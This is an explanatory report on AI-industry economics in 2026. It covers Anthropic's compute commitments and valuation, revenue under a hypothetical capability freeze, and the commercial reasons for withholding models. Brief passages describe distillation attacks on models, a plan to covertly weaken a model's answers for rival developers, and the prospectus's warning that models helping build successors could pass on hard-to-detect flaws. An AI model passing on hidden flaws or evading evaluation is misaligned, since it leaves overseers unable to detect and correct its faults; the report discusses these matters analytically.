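Kahn's total of "at least $475 billion" mixes minimum and maximum commitments. The October filing gave minimums of $269.4 billion for the three large clouds. Adding up to $120.5 billion for SpaceXAI and up to $86 billion for Nscale and Lambda gives $475.9 billion, so maximums make up more than 40% of the total. SpaceXAI's share could shrink the most. Anthropic will pay it about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity arrives, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026), but either side can end the contract from early 2027.

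The totals also grew as Anthropic signed more contracts. An earlier draft, which thezvi quoted from The Wall Street Journal, listed minimums of $111 billion for Google and $31 billion for Microsoft. By November these had risen to $121.3 billion and $44.9 billion.

The $901 billion excludes possible payments under arrangements with no fixed dollar amount, which Anthropic estimated at another $150 billion to $175 billion, according to The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1: Most of the Blanks are Filled* (2026).

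The due dates matter more than the total for judging whether Anthropic can pay. EconoTimes reports that $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026 and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. Nearly all of the rest is due between 2031 and 2045. Sean adds that Anthropic has to pay even the guaranteed minimums only as suppliers deliver the capacity, so a late data centre delays payment.

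### Buying before demand is known

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained at the DealBook Summit in December 2025 why a developer signs such contracts. It has to arrange computing capacity years before it can know how much revenue it will bring. It may lose customers to competitors if it arranges too little, or lack the revenue to pay if it arranges too much. Amodei said Anthropic therefore plans around a scenario near the 10th percentile, a level of growth it expects to exceed about nine times out of ten.

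A hypothetical example shows how growth arriving a year late could bankrupt the company, as he warned. Suppose a developer has annual revenue of $50 billion, expects $150 billion next year and orders $75 billion of computing capacity, half the expected revenue. If revenue stays at $50 billion next year and triples the year after, the developer was wrong only about the date, but next year's computing bill exceeds its revenue by $25 billion. A developer that expected 50% growth and planned to spend the same share on computing would have ordered only $37.5 billion and could have paid for it out of its revenue.

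In general, a one-year delay leaves the computing bill larger than revenue whenever

$$\text{planned computing share of revenue} \times \text{expected growth factor} > 1$$

A developer that spends half its revenue on computing is in danger if it plans to more than double that revenue in a year. It can protect itself by planning for less growth, as Amodei says he does, or by holding enough cash to get through a bad year.

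Buying too little computing capacity is also costly, as Anthropic's short-notice rentals in the third quarter of 2026 showed. Tom's Hardware reports that the company credits its lower computing costs per dollar of revenue in the second quarter to capacity it had bought 12 to 18 months ahead.

Anthropic seems able to survive the first year if its revenue stops growing. If revenue stayed at its third-quarter level, the company would take in about $68 billion over the next twelve months, slightly less than the $70.7 billion of commitments due, and it would also have to pay salaries. But it had $146.6 billion of cash, short-term investments and available bank credit at the end of September, and it has since raised more money by listing its shares.

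Anthropic's commitments are harder to meet in the later years, averaging about $117 billion a year between October 2027 and the end of 2030. If computing still took 58% of revenue, as in the third quarter, Anthropic would need about $200 billion a year in revenue to support them, or three times its current run-rate. It would need more if it signed further contracts, which a growing company would almost certainly do.

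Anthropic gives investors much the same warning in its prospectus. To meet its commitments, it says in a passage quoted by Kahn, it must grow its customer base and "expand revenue rapidly". It also expects its growth rate to decline over time. Because most of its revenue still depends on how much customers use its models, the company offers cheaper tokens to large customers who agree to a minimum spend over several years. So far, customers have promised $13.8 billion under these deals, less than a fifth of what Anthropic owes in the year from October 2026.

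Under one financing agreement, Anthropic may issue up to $42 billion of notes to Broadcom to cover lease payments, normally at 9% interest. If Anthropic's revenue doesn't meet the agreement's conditions, the rate rises to 13% and Broadcom may convert the notes into shares at 85% of the market price. Weak sales would therefore make borrowing more expensive when Anthropic most needed it, and any conversion would leave existing shareholders owning less of the company.

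### Forty times sales

Shareholders have made a similar bet. The day after Anthropic's listing in November 2026, its shares traded at about 40 times its sales over the previous twelve months, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026). Those sales were about $35 billion. The company was worth $1.2 trillion (34 times sales) counting only existing shares, and $1.6 trillion (46 times sales) counting those it had promised to employees and others.

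No single multiple is normal for every company. As an illustration, take eight times sales for a large, profitable software company. This is still a generous price, because with a net profit margin of 25% it means 32 times earnings. For the multiple to fall from 40 to eight while the total value of the shares stays the same, sales have to grow fivefold. But shareholders also want a return. If the value rises by 10% a year, sales must outrun that as well, and the number of years needed is

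$$n = \frac{\ln 5}{\ln\left(\frac{1+g}{1.1}\right)}$$

where *g* is the annual growth rate of sales.

| Sales growth per year | Years to reach 8 times sales | Annual sales by then |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.7 | $226 billion |
| 50% | 5.2 | $287 billion |
| 30% | 9.6 | $438 billion |
| 20% | 18.5 | $1.0 trillion |

The price looks reasonable if sales keep doubling for almost three more years, but very high if growth soon drops to 20%. If growth is slower, sales must also reach a higher final level to justify the price, because shareholders will have waited longer for their return.

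Trailing sales overstate the bet's risk, though, because Anthropic's third-quarter run-rate was nearly double them. If revenue stayed at that level for a year, the multiple would fall from 40 to about 21. If revenue grew 50% a year from the run-rate, the multiple would fall to eight in about three years rather than five. Kaush Amin of US Bank Asset Management told Reuters that the valuation "assumes years of rapid growth", which is fair on either measure.

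### Where capability comes in

The calculations so far concern only revenue, so they would give the same results if Anthropic never improved its models again and tripled its sales by reaching three times as many customers. The growth they assume requires better models only to the extent that customers would otherwise not spend more, or would switch to a rival with a better model.

The cloud companies mostly tell investors about demand. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in October that its cloud business could grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028 and reach $1 trillion of annual revenue in five to ten years. Reaching $1 trillion from the third-quarter run-rate of $184 billion would require growth of about 40% a year over five years, or 18% over ten. Jassy attributed the growth to companies that also buy more ordinary storage and computing when they move AI projects into everyday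 use. Fitzgerald found no mention of superintelligence in either Amazon's or Alphabet's remarks to investors. Neither company needs one particular developer to make a breakthrough, although both would probably sell less computing if developers stopped training new models.

Meta bases its case on efficiency. It told investors that its Muse models take a lot of computing power to run, but that it expects to improve their cost efficiency more than tenfold within a year and make them profitable as revenue grows. This requires technical progress but not more capable models, so a capability cap would leave this part of Meta's plan largely intact.

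Anthropic ties its revenue to capability much more directly. It tells investors that increasingly capable models are essential to growth. It also describes a plan to have its models do more of the work of developing their successors, which is known as recursive self-improvement. thezvi reads this as the core of the business plan, and as a claim that Anthropic will lose to its rivals without recursive self-improvement. On that reading, Anthropic needs faster progress partly to protect its capability lead.

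The prospectus also lists the use of models to help build other models as a risk. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, these models could pass on flaws that would be "difficult to detect or remediate", and new models could arrive too quickly for Anthropic to evaluate and safeguard them.

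## Could existing models repay the investment if capability stopped rising?

Suppose that after November 2026 no developer released a more capable model, whether because of a law, an agreement or failed research. Developers could still make their models cheaper to run, build better products around them and find new customers. Data centre builders would still have hundreds of billions of dollars to recover, but that sum would stop growing once they stopped building. Recovering it would depend mainly on how much more work customers gave to the same models, and on what developers could charge once their rivals had caught up.

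### How far existing models have spread

Only about a quarter of American employers report using AI. The US Census Bureau asks a sample of employers every two weeks whether they used AI in any business function during the previous two weeks. The bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that the share stayed between 17% and 20% from mid-December 2025 to early May 2026. It had reached 24.6% by early October, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* (2026), a compilation of the bureau's figures by the consultancy Kent Applied. If the share kept rising at the previous eleven months' pace of about 0.7 percentage points a month, half of employers would be using AI by late 2029.

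Large firms are well ahead. The programmer Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, averaged six surveys up to early October and found that 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, against 21% to 24% of those with fewer than 50. (His title refers to an executive order that made the bureau rename AI in its questionnaire later that month. The overall share barely moved afterwards, so the new name does not seem to have confused many people.)

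*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that from November 2025 to January 2026, 57% of the firms that used AI had it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. Two-thirds used it only to help staff with their tasks, and 2% of firms reported cutting jobs because of it.

Other surveys give much higher figures, partly because they cover different people. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), which draws on spending through Ramp, reports that more than half of businesses paid for an AI product in September 2026. Businesses that use Ramp may not resemble the average employer, and a single cheap subscription counts as much as a large contract. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), from the consultancy McKinsey, found regular AI use in at least one function at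 89% of respondents' organisations, but more than a third of the respondents whose company size it gives worked for companies with over $1 billion in revenue. Only 44% said their organisation was scaling AI across the business. Individuals have also adopted AI faster than their employers. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 41% of individuals used generative AI for work in November 2025, when about 18% of firms had adopted AI.

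These figures all leave room for growth without better models, but new users do not always bring in much money. Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 graduates of its training programme for small businesses and found that 73% of those using AI paid nothing for it or less than $100 a month, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* (2026). If six million businesses, roughly the number of US employers, each paid $100 a month, they would spend $7.2 billion a year, less than half of what Anthropic alone took in during the third quarter of 2026.

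AI companies earn far more from heavy use by fewer customers than from light use by many. The Indian Express reported that Anthropic had over 11,900 customers who each brought in at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026, up from about 950 a year earlier. If capability stopped rising, revenue would therefore depend less on reaching the remaining three-quarters of employers than on whether existing customers could give current models many more tasks.

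### Slow organisations or weak models?

*AI as Normal Technology*, a presentation by the computer scientist Narayanan of his work with Sayash Kapoor, divides the spread of a technology into invention, innovation and diffusion. Researchers invent a method such as the large language model, companies turn it into a product such as a code editor, and people gradually adopt the product and change how they work. In an example from a review on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss new work, somebody has to build a legal research tool around the model and then persuade law firms to adopt it widely. Narayanan and Kapoor regard most advances in generative AI so far as invention, and diffusion as still a distant goal.

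A capability freeze would stop one kind of invention, but the other two stages could continue. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, most of the commercial effect of current models is still to come. That is less reassuring for a company that has to repay a five-year loan, because slow diffusion also delays revenue.

The most detailed evidence of what happens after people adopt AI comes from programming. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer in the same week one year earlier, because many developers who appeared not to use AI in the same year might have been using it privately.

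Code-completion tools raised the number of commits (saved batches of code changes) by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the programmer brought the total gain to 140%, and agents that work on their own brought it to 180%. But the number of projects rose by only 50% and software releases by 30%. In four large app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found more new apps but no increase in the use of new apps during their first three months.

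They explain the gap by the work that people still do between writing code and releasing it, such as reviewing changes. Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input can replace another, with zero meaning that it cannot. Demirer and colleagues estimate it at 0.25 between AI's output at one stage and human effort at the next. A simplified version of their model, with equal weights chosen here for illustration, gives an idea of how restrictive that is:

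$$\text{output} = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}C^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

*C* is the amount of code and *H* is the human effort spent reviewing and releasing it, and both start at 1. Doubling the code alone raises output by 21%, and even an unlimited supply of code would raise it by only 26%. Doubling both code and human effort would double output.

A company in this position would gain little from a model that wrote code even faster, so it would lose little if capability stopped rising. It could gain more by reorganising. Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity* reports Demirer's suggestion that companies use smaller teams and move the freed staff to the later stages. But better models could still help, because each generation of tools in the study did more than the last, and a future model might write code that needs less review. The study's figures also leave out software that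 companies build for internal use, so they may miss some of the gains that large customers are paying for.

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, thinks missing abilities are the main obstacle. In an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), he wrote that he had spent over a hundred hours trying to get models to edit transcripts and choose clips for his show. Their first attempts were passable, but they didn't learn from his corrections as his human editors did. Trenton Bricken, an Anthropic researcher, had told him that even if AI progress stopped, companies could automate white-collar jobs within five years because data on each job was easy to collect. Patel answered that under 25% of white-collar employment would disappear in that case.

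In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) also rejected slow diffusion as an excuse. He argued that companies put skilled new employees to work quickly and would do the same with AI if it had a skilled employee's abilities.

Patel was writing about 2025 models, so his 25% is probably too low for a freeze that began in late 2026. Two forecasters who replied to his first essay disagreed with parts of it. Ryan Greenblatt also doubted that companies would automate white-collar work on a large scale without further progress, but he thought that for most useful tasks the models had more basic weaknesses than an inability to learn on the job. Daniel Kokotajlo gave even odds that models would learn on the job by the end of 2028, whereas Patel's forecast was 2032. A freeze would rule out learning on the job, which Patel expects to make models enormously more valuable.

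McKinsey's survey helps a little in judging whether slow organisations or weak models are holding back adoption, because large and small companies can buy the same models. Among companies with over $1 billion in revenue, the share scaling AI agents rose from 27% to 40% in a year, while among smaller companies it stayed at 22%. Better models alone cannot explain that difference, although large companies may have more work that suits agents. About 20% of respondents also said that operating costs had limited their use of AI, and falling prices would ease that limit even if capability stopped rising.

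The financial results are less encouraging. The share of respondents who credited AI with any contribution to operating profit stayed at 37%, even though more of their organisations were scaling it. This is consistent with Patel's argument, but it could also be because organisations are slow to reorganise. Either way, customers who see no profit from AI may eventually cut their spending.

Existing models could support a large market even on fairly pessimistic assumptions about what they can do. Patel estimates that knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year. If existing models could do 5% of $20 trillion worth of work, and developers charged a fifth of the wages saved, they would collect $200 billion a year. That is about three times Anthropic's run-rate revenue in the third quarter, but competition could force developers to charge less.

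### One developer's accounts after a freeze

A hypothetical developer has revenue of 100. It spends 35 on inference, 45 on research and training, and 15 on everything else, which leaves a profit of 5. After the freeze, it cuts research and training to 5.

In the first case, the company's product stays distinct because customers value its tools, reliability or support. The company lowers its price by 20% and sells 40% more. In the second case, several rivals offer an equally good model, so the product becomes a commodity. The price falls by 60% and sales volume rises by 80%.

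| | Before the freeze | Distinct product | Commodity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 100 | 112 | 72 |
| Inference | 35 | 49 | 63 |
| Research and training | 45 | 5 | 5 |
| Other costs | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Profit | 5 | 43 | −11 |
| Profit if the developer still owes 30 of the saved research cost | n/a | 13 | −41 |

The developer makes its profit of 43 only because it can stop paying for research on new models without losing the customers it won with the old ones. Revenue rises by 12 but inference costs rise by 14, so sales contribute 2 less than before.

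The price cut causes the loss in the commodity case. Each unit of work still costs 0.35 to serve but sells for only 0.40, which leaves 0.05 towards other costs. The developer would need four times its original volume to break even. It might reach that volume if the number of adopters doubled and each one doubled its use, but that would probably take years.

The last row adds take-or-pay contracts for computing that the developer reserved for training and no longer needs. In this row, those machines stand idle while the developer rents others for its new customers. If the developer could use the idle machines to serve those customers, the profit of 13 would rise to 27, and the loss of 41 would shrink to 13. Anthropic could probably do this because it has a shared pool of machines.

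The table also holds the cost of serving each unit constant. If that cost halved and the price stayed the same, the commodity case would turn from a loss of 11 into a profit of about 20. But rivals' costs would probably fall too, and in a commodity market they would pass much of the saving on to customers, so cheaper inference helps a developer's profit most when its competitors cannot match it.

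Which case is more realistic depends on how quickly rivals catch up. Open-weight models are close enough behind the leaders that they might match them within about half a year of a freeze. Patel makes a similar point about the large developers, which have quickly copied one another's advances through some mix of hiring, rumour and reverse engineering. But businesses that have built software around one supplier's tools would not all leave at once. If half of the developer's business stayed distinct and half became a commodity, it would make a profit of 16, or a loss of 14 with the unwanted contracts.

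### Living off existing data centres

Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, expects cloud companies to profit from a freeze. He compared a slowdown with Amazon's pullback from building warehouses. "They'll just all stop building data centers and just digest what they have," he told Roytburg.

Amazon's results for the third quarter of 2026 illustrate the potential gain from lower capex. Its operations generated roughly $45 billion in cash before capex. If it had spent $30 billion on capex instead of $79 billion, with the same sales, its free cash flow would have been about $15 billion.

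That would not mean that Amazon had recovered its investment. A company that spends $100 on a data centre and collects $15 a year from it for five years has positive cash flow as soon as it stops building, but gets back only $75. According to The Business Times, Microsoft and Amazon together report AI revenue of $60 billion to $70 billion a year, against about $400 billion of capital spending in 2026. If chips last five years, and with the return and operating costs assumed earlier, that revenue would have to grow two- to threefold to pay for 2026's spending alone. Some of the spending is on warehouses and ordinary cloud services, so the real gap is smaller.

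A freeze would also remove one of the cloud companies' main sources of demand. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent at least 2.4 times as much on computing for its own work, mainly training and research, as on serving customers. If it stopped all of that work, customers would have to use about 3.4 times as much computing before Anthropic needed the same capacity again. At the third quarter's growth rate, that would take about nine months, but some of that growth probably came from new models.

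Amazon's own growing sales filled its warehouses, and a warehouse can hold almost any product for decades. A cloud company has a harder problem because it depends on customers who may themselves be losing money, and its chips lose value while it waits for demand to grow. Luria's argument is therefore strongest for a company with many other customers and plenty of cash.

### Railways, optical fibre and chips

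Investors have lost money on useful infrastructure before. Britain's railway boom collapsed in 1847 and ruined thousands of investors, and overbuilt lines in the United States contributed to financial panics later in the century. In the late 1990s, telecommunications companies spent roughly $500 billion on networks, but by 2001 only a few percent of the optical fibre laid in America was in use. WorldCom, Global Crossing and dozens of other companies collapsed, although internet traffic eventually filled the network, according to The Business Times.

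Demand for railways and fibre networks came too late for the investors who paid to build them. Track and fibre lasted for decades, so later investors could buy a bankrupt network for a few cents on the dollar and profit when traffic arrived. A similar delay would hurt owners of AI chips more, because the chips earn money for a much shorter time.

Suppose a network and a set of chips each cost $100, and each would earn its owner a 10% annual return if customers came immediately. The network lasts 20 years and the chips last five. If customers come two years late, the network is worth about $80 to its first owner and the chips about $54. If customers come five years late, the network is worth about $55 and the chips are worth nothing.

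Some of the AI investment would last longer. Buildings, cooling systems and power connections would still be useful to a later owner, and a trained model does not wear out. A freeze might also extend the working life of existing chips. If developers bought far fewer new chips, chipmakers would have less money and less reason to develop better ones, and old chips would lose value more slowly. But owners could not count on this, because a limit on models does not stop chip research.

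Demand for computing in 2026 also looks stronger than demand for fibre did in 2001. Most of the fibre was unused, whereas Microsoft says that customers want more computing than it can supply. The Census Bureau's figures for AI adoption rose fairly steadily through 2026, although The Business Times argues that adoption comes in bursts separated by long plateaus. The comparison with fibre is more worrying for capacity that builders have ordered but not finished, because it might arrive after developers have stopped training.

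### Who could be repaid

Microsoft, Amazon and Google would have the best chance of recovering their investment. They can rent computing to businesses that do not train models, use some of it themselves and cut construction. Chips bought for training would probably earn them less than planned. Meta has no comparable cloud business, so its return would depend on whether existing models could bring in enough advertising or users.

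Neoclouds and Oracle have less time to recover their investment. Oracle has a contract worth about $300 billion to supply computing to OpenAI, and it has borrowed heavily to fulfil it. Oracle could collect the rent and repay its lenders if OpenAI's product stayed distinct, but if models became commodities, OpenAI might not be able to pay, and Oracle would have to find new tenants while many other owners were also trying to rent out chips. The chips would sell for little in such a glut, so lenders to Oracle and the neoclouds could be repaid in full only if the rent lasted long enough.

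If capability stopped rising, developers could become profitable and still disappoint their shareholders. The distinct-product example, applied to Anthropic's run-rate revenue of about $68 billion, would give an annual profit of about $29 billion. The company's November 2026 value of up to $1.6 trillion would be 55 times that profit, or about 180 times its profit if it still owed rent on unused training capacity. People who bought shares at that price would need years of further growth from the same models. Early investors, who paid much less, could do well with far less growth. In the commodity case, there would be no profit for either group.

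Chipmakers have already received payment for the chips they have delivered, so a freeze would mainly reduce their future sales. Nvidia has more at risk because it has invested $30 billion in OpenAI, guaranteed up to $105 billion in leases on a data centre campus and agreed to buy computing that CoreWeave cannot sell. If existing models did not attract enough paying customers, Nvidia could lose money on chips it had already sold.

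## When does a company profit from holding a model back?

Even without an industry-wide freeze, a developer can profit from holding back a finished model if selling it would cost more than it would earn. The training money is already spent, so it doesn't affect this comparison. Selling the model could take computing capacity from other customers, let rivals copy its abilities, reduce sales of the developer's older models, or lead to lawsuits. A developer could hold back for any of these reasons without thinking the model is dangerous.

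### Too few machines

When a developer is short of chips, running a new model means taking machines away from its existing ones. Suppose an existing model earns $10 per machine-hour. A new model sells for 2.5 times as much per token but needs four times as much computing per token, so it earns $6.25 per machine-hour. Each machine moved to the new model would earn $3.75 less an hour, so the developer would do better to wait for more machines or a more efficient version.

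Rolfes told Morningstar that a computing shortage forces Anthropic to limit usage, delay new customers or buy capacity that is scarcer and perhaps more expensive. Flat-rate subscriptions add to the problem. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that a $200 plan buys Claude tokens with a list price of $8,000. A subscriber who used all of them would pay 2.5 cents on the dollar, so serving that subscriber would be a poor use of scarce machines.

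Limited computing capacity may be one reason Anthropic restricted the release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, initially to about 50 organisations. AllMind's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release*, a machine-written summary, lists safety, computing constraints and strategic incentives among the reasons. Anthropic may not have given all three itself, so the claim needs checking. The summary also puts the price at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, 2.5 times what Anthropic later charged for Fable 5.1. If those prices are right, they show why a shortage of capacity rarely justifies withholding a model completely, since a developer can raise the price until demand fits the machines it has.

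### Copying

A developer that fears distillation has a reason to choose its customers carefully, because 50 vetted organisations are easier to monitor than millions of users. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes campaigns that averaged about 670 exchanges per fraudulent account. A busy programmer could plausibly reach that number, so a developer may struggle to spot copiers by volume alone.

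Restricting access also reduces sales. Suppose a model on general release earns $1 billion a month until rivals copy it, which takes four months, and $200 million a month afterwards. The developer earns $4.8 billion over eight months. If a restricted release delays copying until the end of the eight months, it has to earn $600 million a month to match that, or 60% of what the general release earns each month before rivals copy the model.

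A developer can sometimes avoid this choice by keeping its largest model private and selling a small one trained on the larger model's outputs. Copiers would then see only the small model's answers. Anthropic notes in the same complaint that distillation is a legitimate method and that developers routinely use it on their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions for customers.

However, a company that keeps a model private gets no data on how customers use it. Stratechery regards real-world use as the most powerful source of improvement for a leading developer, and thinks this is a major reason Anthropic and OpenAI subsidise their subscriptions.

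### Using the best model in-house

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that it had no plans to release an internal model it called Model 2. Its staff used Model 2 and Mythos 5 "heavily" for coding, agentic work and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The company told Axios that Model 2 was one of the exploratory models it routinely trains and does not intend to release.

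thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of substituting for Anthropic's researchers, against 50.3% for Mythos 5. A model like this can be worth a great deal to a company with a large research budget. Anthropic spent roughly $9.6 billion on research and development in the first half of 2026, on the estimate derived from OnlyCFO's figures. If a better internal model made that work 5% more productive, it would be worth about $480 million per half-year. That is still far less than the $3.6 billion that new releases may have contributed in the third quarter alone, although a head start in research could be worth more than the labour it saves.

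A developer can usually use a model and sell it too. Internal use is a reason to withhold the model only if computing capacity is scarce or if customers would use the model to catch up. The second concern clearly mattered to Anthropic when it released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with added safeguards. Anthropic announced in the system card, the document that describes a model's abilities and risks, that it would make Fable less effective for anyone developing frontier language models. It expected this limit to affect about 0.03% of traffic and fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

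Anthropic justified the block on safety grounds, saying that other developers might build equally risky systems without comparable safeguards. It also noted that its terms already forbade customers from using Claude to develop competing models, so the block served that purpose too. Anthropic first planned to hide the block from users, but after criticism it chose to pass the affected requests to Opus 4.8 and tell the user.

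### Competing with one's own products

A developer that releases a better model takes sales from its older ones. In 1962 the economist Kenneth Arrow showed that this gives a monopolist less reason to innovate than a newcomer, an idea economists now call the replacement effect. *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (Gilbert, 2006) describes the incentive to innovate as the difference between a company's profit with and without the innovation.

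Suppose a monopolist earns 60 from its current product and would earn 100 from a better one, a gain of 40. A newcomer with no existing profit would gain 45 by selling the better product against the monopolist's old one. The newcomer therefore has more reason to innovate, even though the monopolist would earn more from the better product.

In 1982, Richard Gilbert and David Newbery dropped Arrow's assumption that no newcomer could threaten the monopolist. If a newcomer innovates first, the monopolist becomes one of two sellers and earns perhaps 25, compared with 100 if it innovates first itself. It would therefore pay up to 75 to be first, while the newcomer would pay at most 45, so the threat of entry can make the monopolist innovate first.

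Gilbert lists the assumptions behind this result. The company that spends most must be almost certain to win, its patent must keep others out, and the incumbent must have no competitors in the old technology. Other economists soon showed that the result depends heavily on these assumptions. Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, found that a newcomer who is better at research always wins if the winner can sell the patent afterwards. Reinganum (1984), in *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly*, assumed that the outcome of research is uncertain and found that the incumbent invests less than the challenger. Etro, in *Innovation by Leaders*, found the opposite when anyone can join the race and the incumbent can commit to its spending in advance.

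AI developers fit neither Arrow's model nor Gilbert and Newbery's exactly. Arrow's monopolist keeps its old profits if it does nothing, whereas Anthropic could lose customers to OpenAI, Google or an open-weight model. Gilbert and Newbery's model is closer, because a developer that waits risks losing sales to a competitor. But the winner in their model keeps everyone else out, and a developer that trains a model first cannot stop others from training a similar one.

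A small change to Arrow's calculation covers a market with close rivals:

$$\text{gain from release} = N - kO$$

*N* is the developer's profit if it releases the new model, *O* is what its existing models would earn if rivals also held back, and *k* is the share of *O* it would keep by holding back. Suppose *N* is 70 and *O* is 60. A secure monopolist would keep all 60 by holding back (*k* = 1), so it gains only 10 from a release. A developer that would lose half of the 60 to rivals (*k* = 0.5) gains 40. If safety testing and support for the new model cost another 20, the monopolist would withhold it and the developer with rivals would release it.

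The replacement effect is therefore a weak reason to withhold a model in 2026, when several developers have models of similar quality. It would matter more if a developer had a long lead or customers were slow to switch. *Competition and Innovation* (Shapiro, 2012) argues that companies have more reason to innovate when a better product wins sales from rivals, and less when rivals quickly copy it. Distillation could therefore discourage a developer from paying for the next model, even if releasing its current one is still profitable.

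In Gilbert and Newbery's model, an incumbent may also patent a technology and leave it unused, as Tauman, Weiss and Zhao (2017) explain. This pays when the patent costs less than the profit it protects. Withholding an AI model offers no such protection, because it does not stop a rival from training and selling an equally good one.

### Selling a restricted version

A company can sometimes earn more by selling a deliberately worse version of its product alongside the full one. Deneckere and McAfee (*Damaged Goods*, 1996) called such versions damaged goods. *Pricing Damaged Goods* (McAfee, 2007) gives the example of a Sharp DVD player that could play European discs, but the plastic cover of its remote control hid the button needed to do so. Sharp also sold a more expensive player that openly offered this feature.

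Suppose an AI developer has 100 possible customers and pays nothing to serve them. Ten are specialists who value the full model at 100 and a restricted version at 40. The other 90 are ordinary users who value the full model at 42 and the restricted one at 40.

| What the developer sells | Revenue from specialists | Revenue from ordinary users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model at 42 | 420 | 3,780 | 4,200 |
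| Full model at 100 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Full model at 100, restricted model at 40 | 1,000 | 3,600 | 4,600 |
| Full model at 100, restricted model at 30, if everyone values it at only 30 | 1,000 | 2,700 | 3,700 |

The developer earns 400 more by selling both versions than by selling only the full model, because specialists pay far more and ordinary users pay only slightly less. If everyone values the restricted version at only 30, selling both earns the developer 500 less than selling everyone the full model at 42. The two strategies earn the same when ordinary users value the restricted version at about 35.6.

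The restriction must also lower the model's value to specialists enough. If they valued the restricted version at 80, they could buy it for 40 and be 40 better off, so the developer could charge them no more than 60 for the full model. The developer's total would fall back to 4,200.

McAfee's general condition is that the restricted version must keep a smaller share of the full version's value for customers who value the full version more, with both values measured after subtracting the cost of serving a customer. In the profitable example, it keeps 95% for ordinary users but 40% for specialists. A restriction that removed the same share for everyone would not be profitable. McAfee assumes that valuations vary smoothly between customers. With only two groups, keeping a smaller share for the higher-value group is not enough to make the restriction profitable, as the last row of the table shows.

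Serving costs do not necessarily change the result. If each customer cost 10 to serve, the single version and the profitable pair would each earn 1,000 less, and the difference would still be 400.

Specialists lose out in this example, but Deneckere and McAfee found that damaged goods can leave everyone better off. Suppose the specialists valued the full model at 500 and the restricted one at 50. With one version, the developer would charge 500 and sell only to specialists. With two, it could charge 490 for the full model and 40 for the restricted one. Specialists would then save 10 each, ordinary users would get a model worth what they paid, and the developer would earn 3,500 more.

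Blocking a model from helping with cyberattacks or biological work may come close to the profitable kind of restriction. Most customers never ask a model to exploit a software flaw, but a security company might pay a lot for one that can. Anthropic built safeguards for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry into Fable 5 and kept Mythos for selected customers. Axios reported that OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra in August because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. A developer might block the same abilities for the general public whether it cared only about misuse or only about revenue.

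Companies would probably charge specialists differently. AllMind reports that Anthropic donated $100 million in credits to organisations using Mythos Preview. Giving away credits fits poorly with charging specialists as much as they will pay, although it can also attract customers who pay later.

### Lawsuits and trust

Anthropic told investors that people could sue it over harm its models cause and that it might not be able to buy enough insurance. Even the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe, according to the prospectus passage quoted by CBS News. A 1% chance of a $300 billion claim has an expected cost of $3 billion, nearly as much as the estimated $3.6 billion contribution from a quarter of new releases. Without insurance, the company would also face a small chance of losing more than all the cash and credit it held in September.

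But shareholders cannot lose more than their shares are worth, so they have no financial reason to take full account of harm beyond that amount. Liability therefore encourages caution less strongly for the worst accidents than for those a company could pay for.

Business customers may also pay for caution. Anthropic warned that failing to manage safety risks would hurt its brand and business, and that it might not correctly identify which abilities to restrict, according to NDTV Profit. A bank deciding which model may read its customers' files could prefer a developer with a record of delaying releases over safety concerns. Publicly withholding a model can also advertise both the developer's caution and its technical strength.

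In *What Anthropic’s too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO*, Nolan (2026) called withholding Mythos unusual for a company preparing to sell shares, but said it could pay off in the long run. Anthropic was then worth about $380 billion. By November its value had at least tripled, but its revenue had also grown very quickly, so we can't tell from the rise whether withholding Mythos helped.

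Safety measures can also put customers off. With Fable 5, Anthropic began keeping usage data for 30 days, even on business plans where it had previously promised to keep none. Anthropic said it needed the data to catch attempts to get around its safeguards and would not use it for training. Stratechery doubts that the promise not to train on the data will last, because the data is so valuable for improving models. It also argues that the original plan to weaken Fable's answers without telling users confirmed some critics' worst fears about Anthropic as a supply-chain risk.

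### Telling the motives apart

Outsiders rarely see the staff discussions, test results and sales forecasts behind a developer's decision not to release a model. thezvi finds several plausible reasons for keeping Model 2 private. It might be highly specialised for internal work or too dangerous to release, or Anthropic might worry about accelerating other developers. Anthropic says only that the model was exploratory. These explanations could all be partly true.

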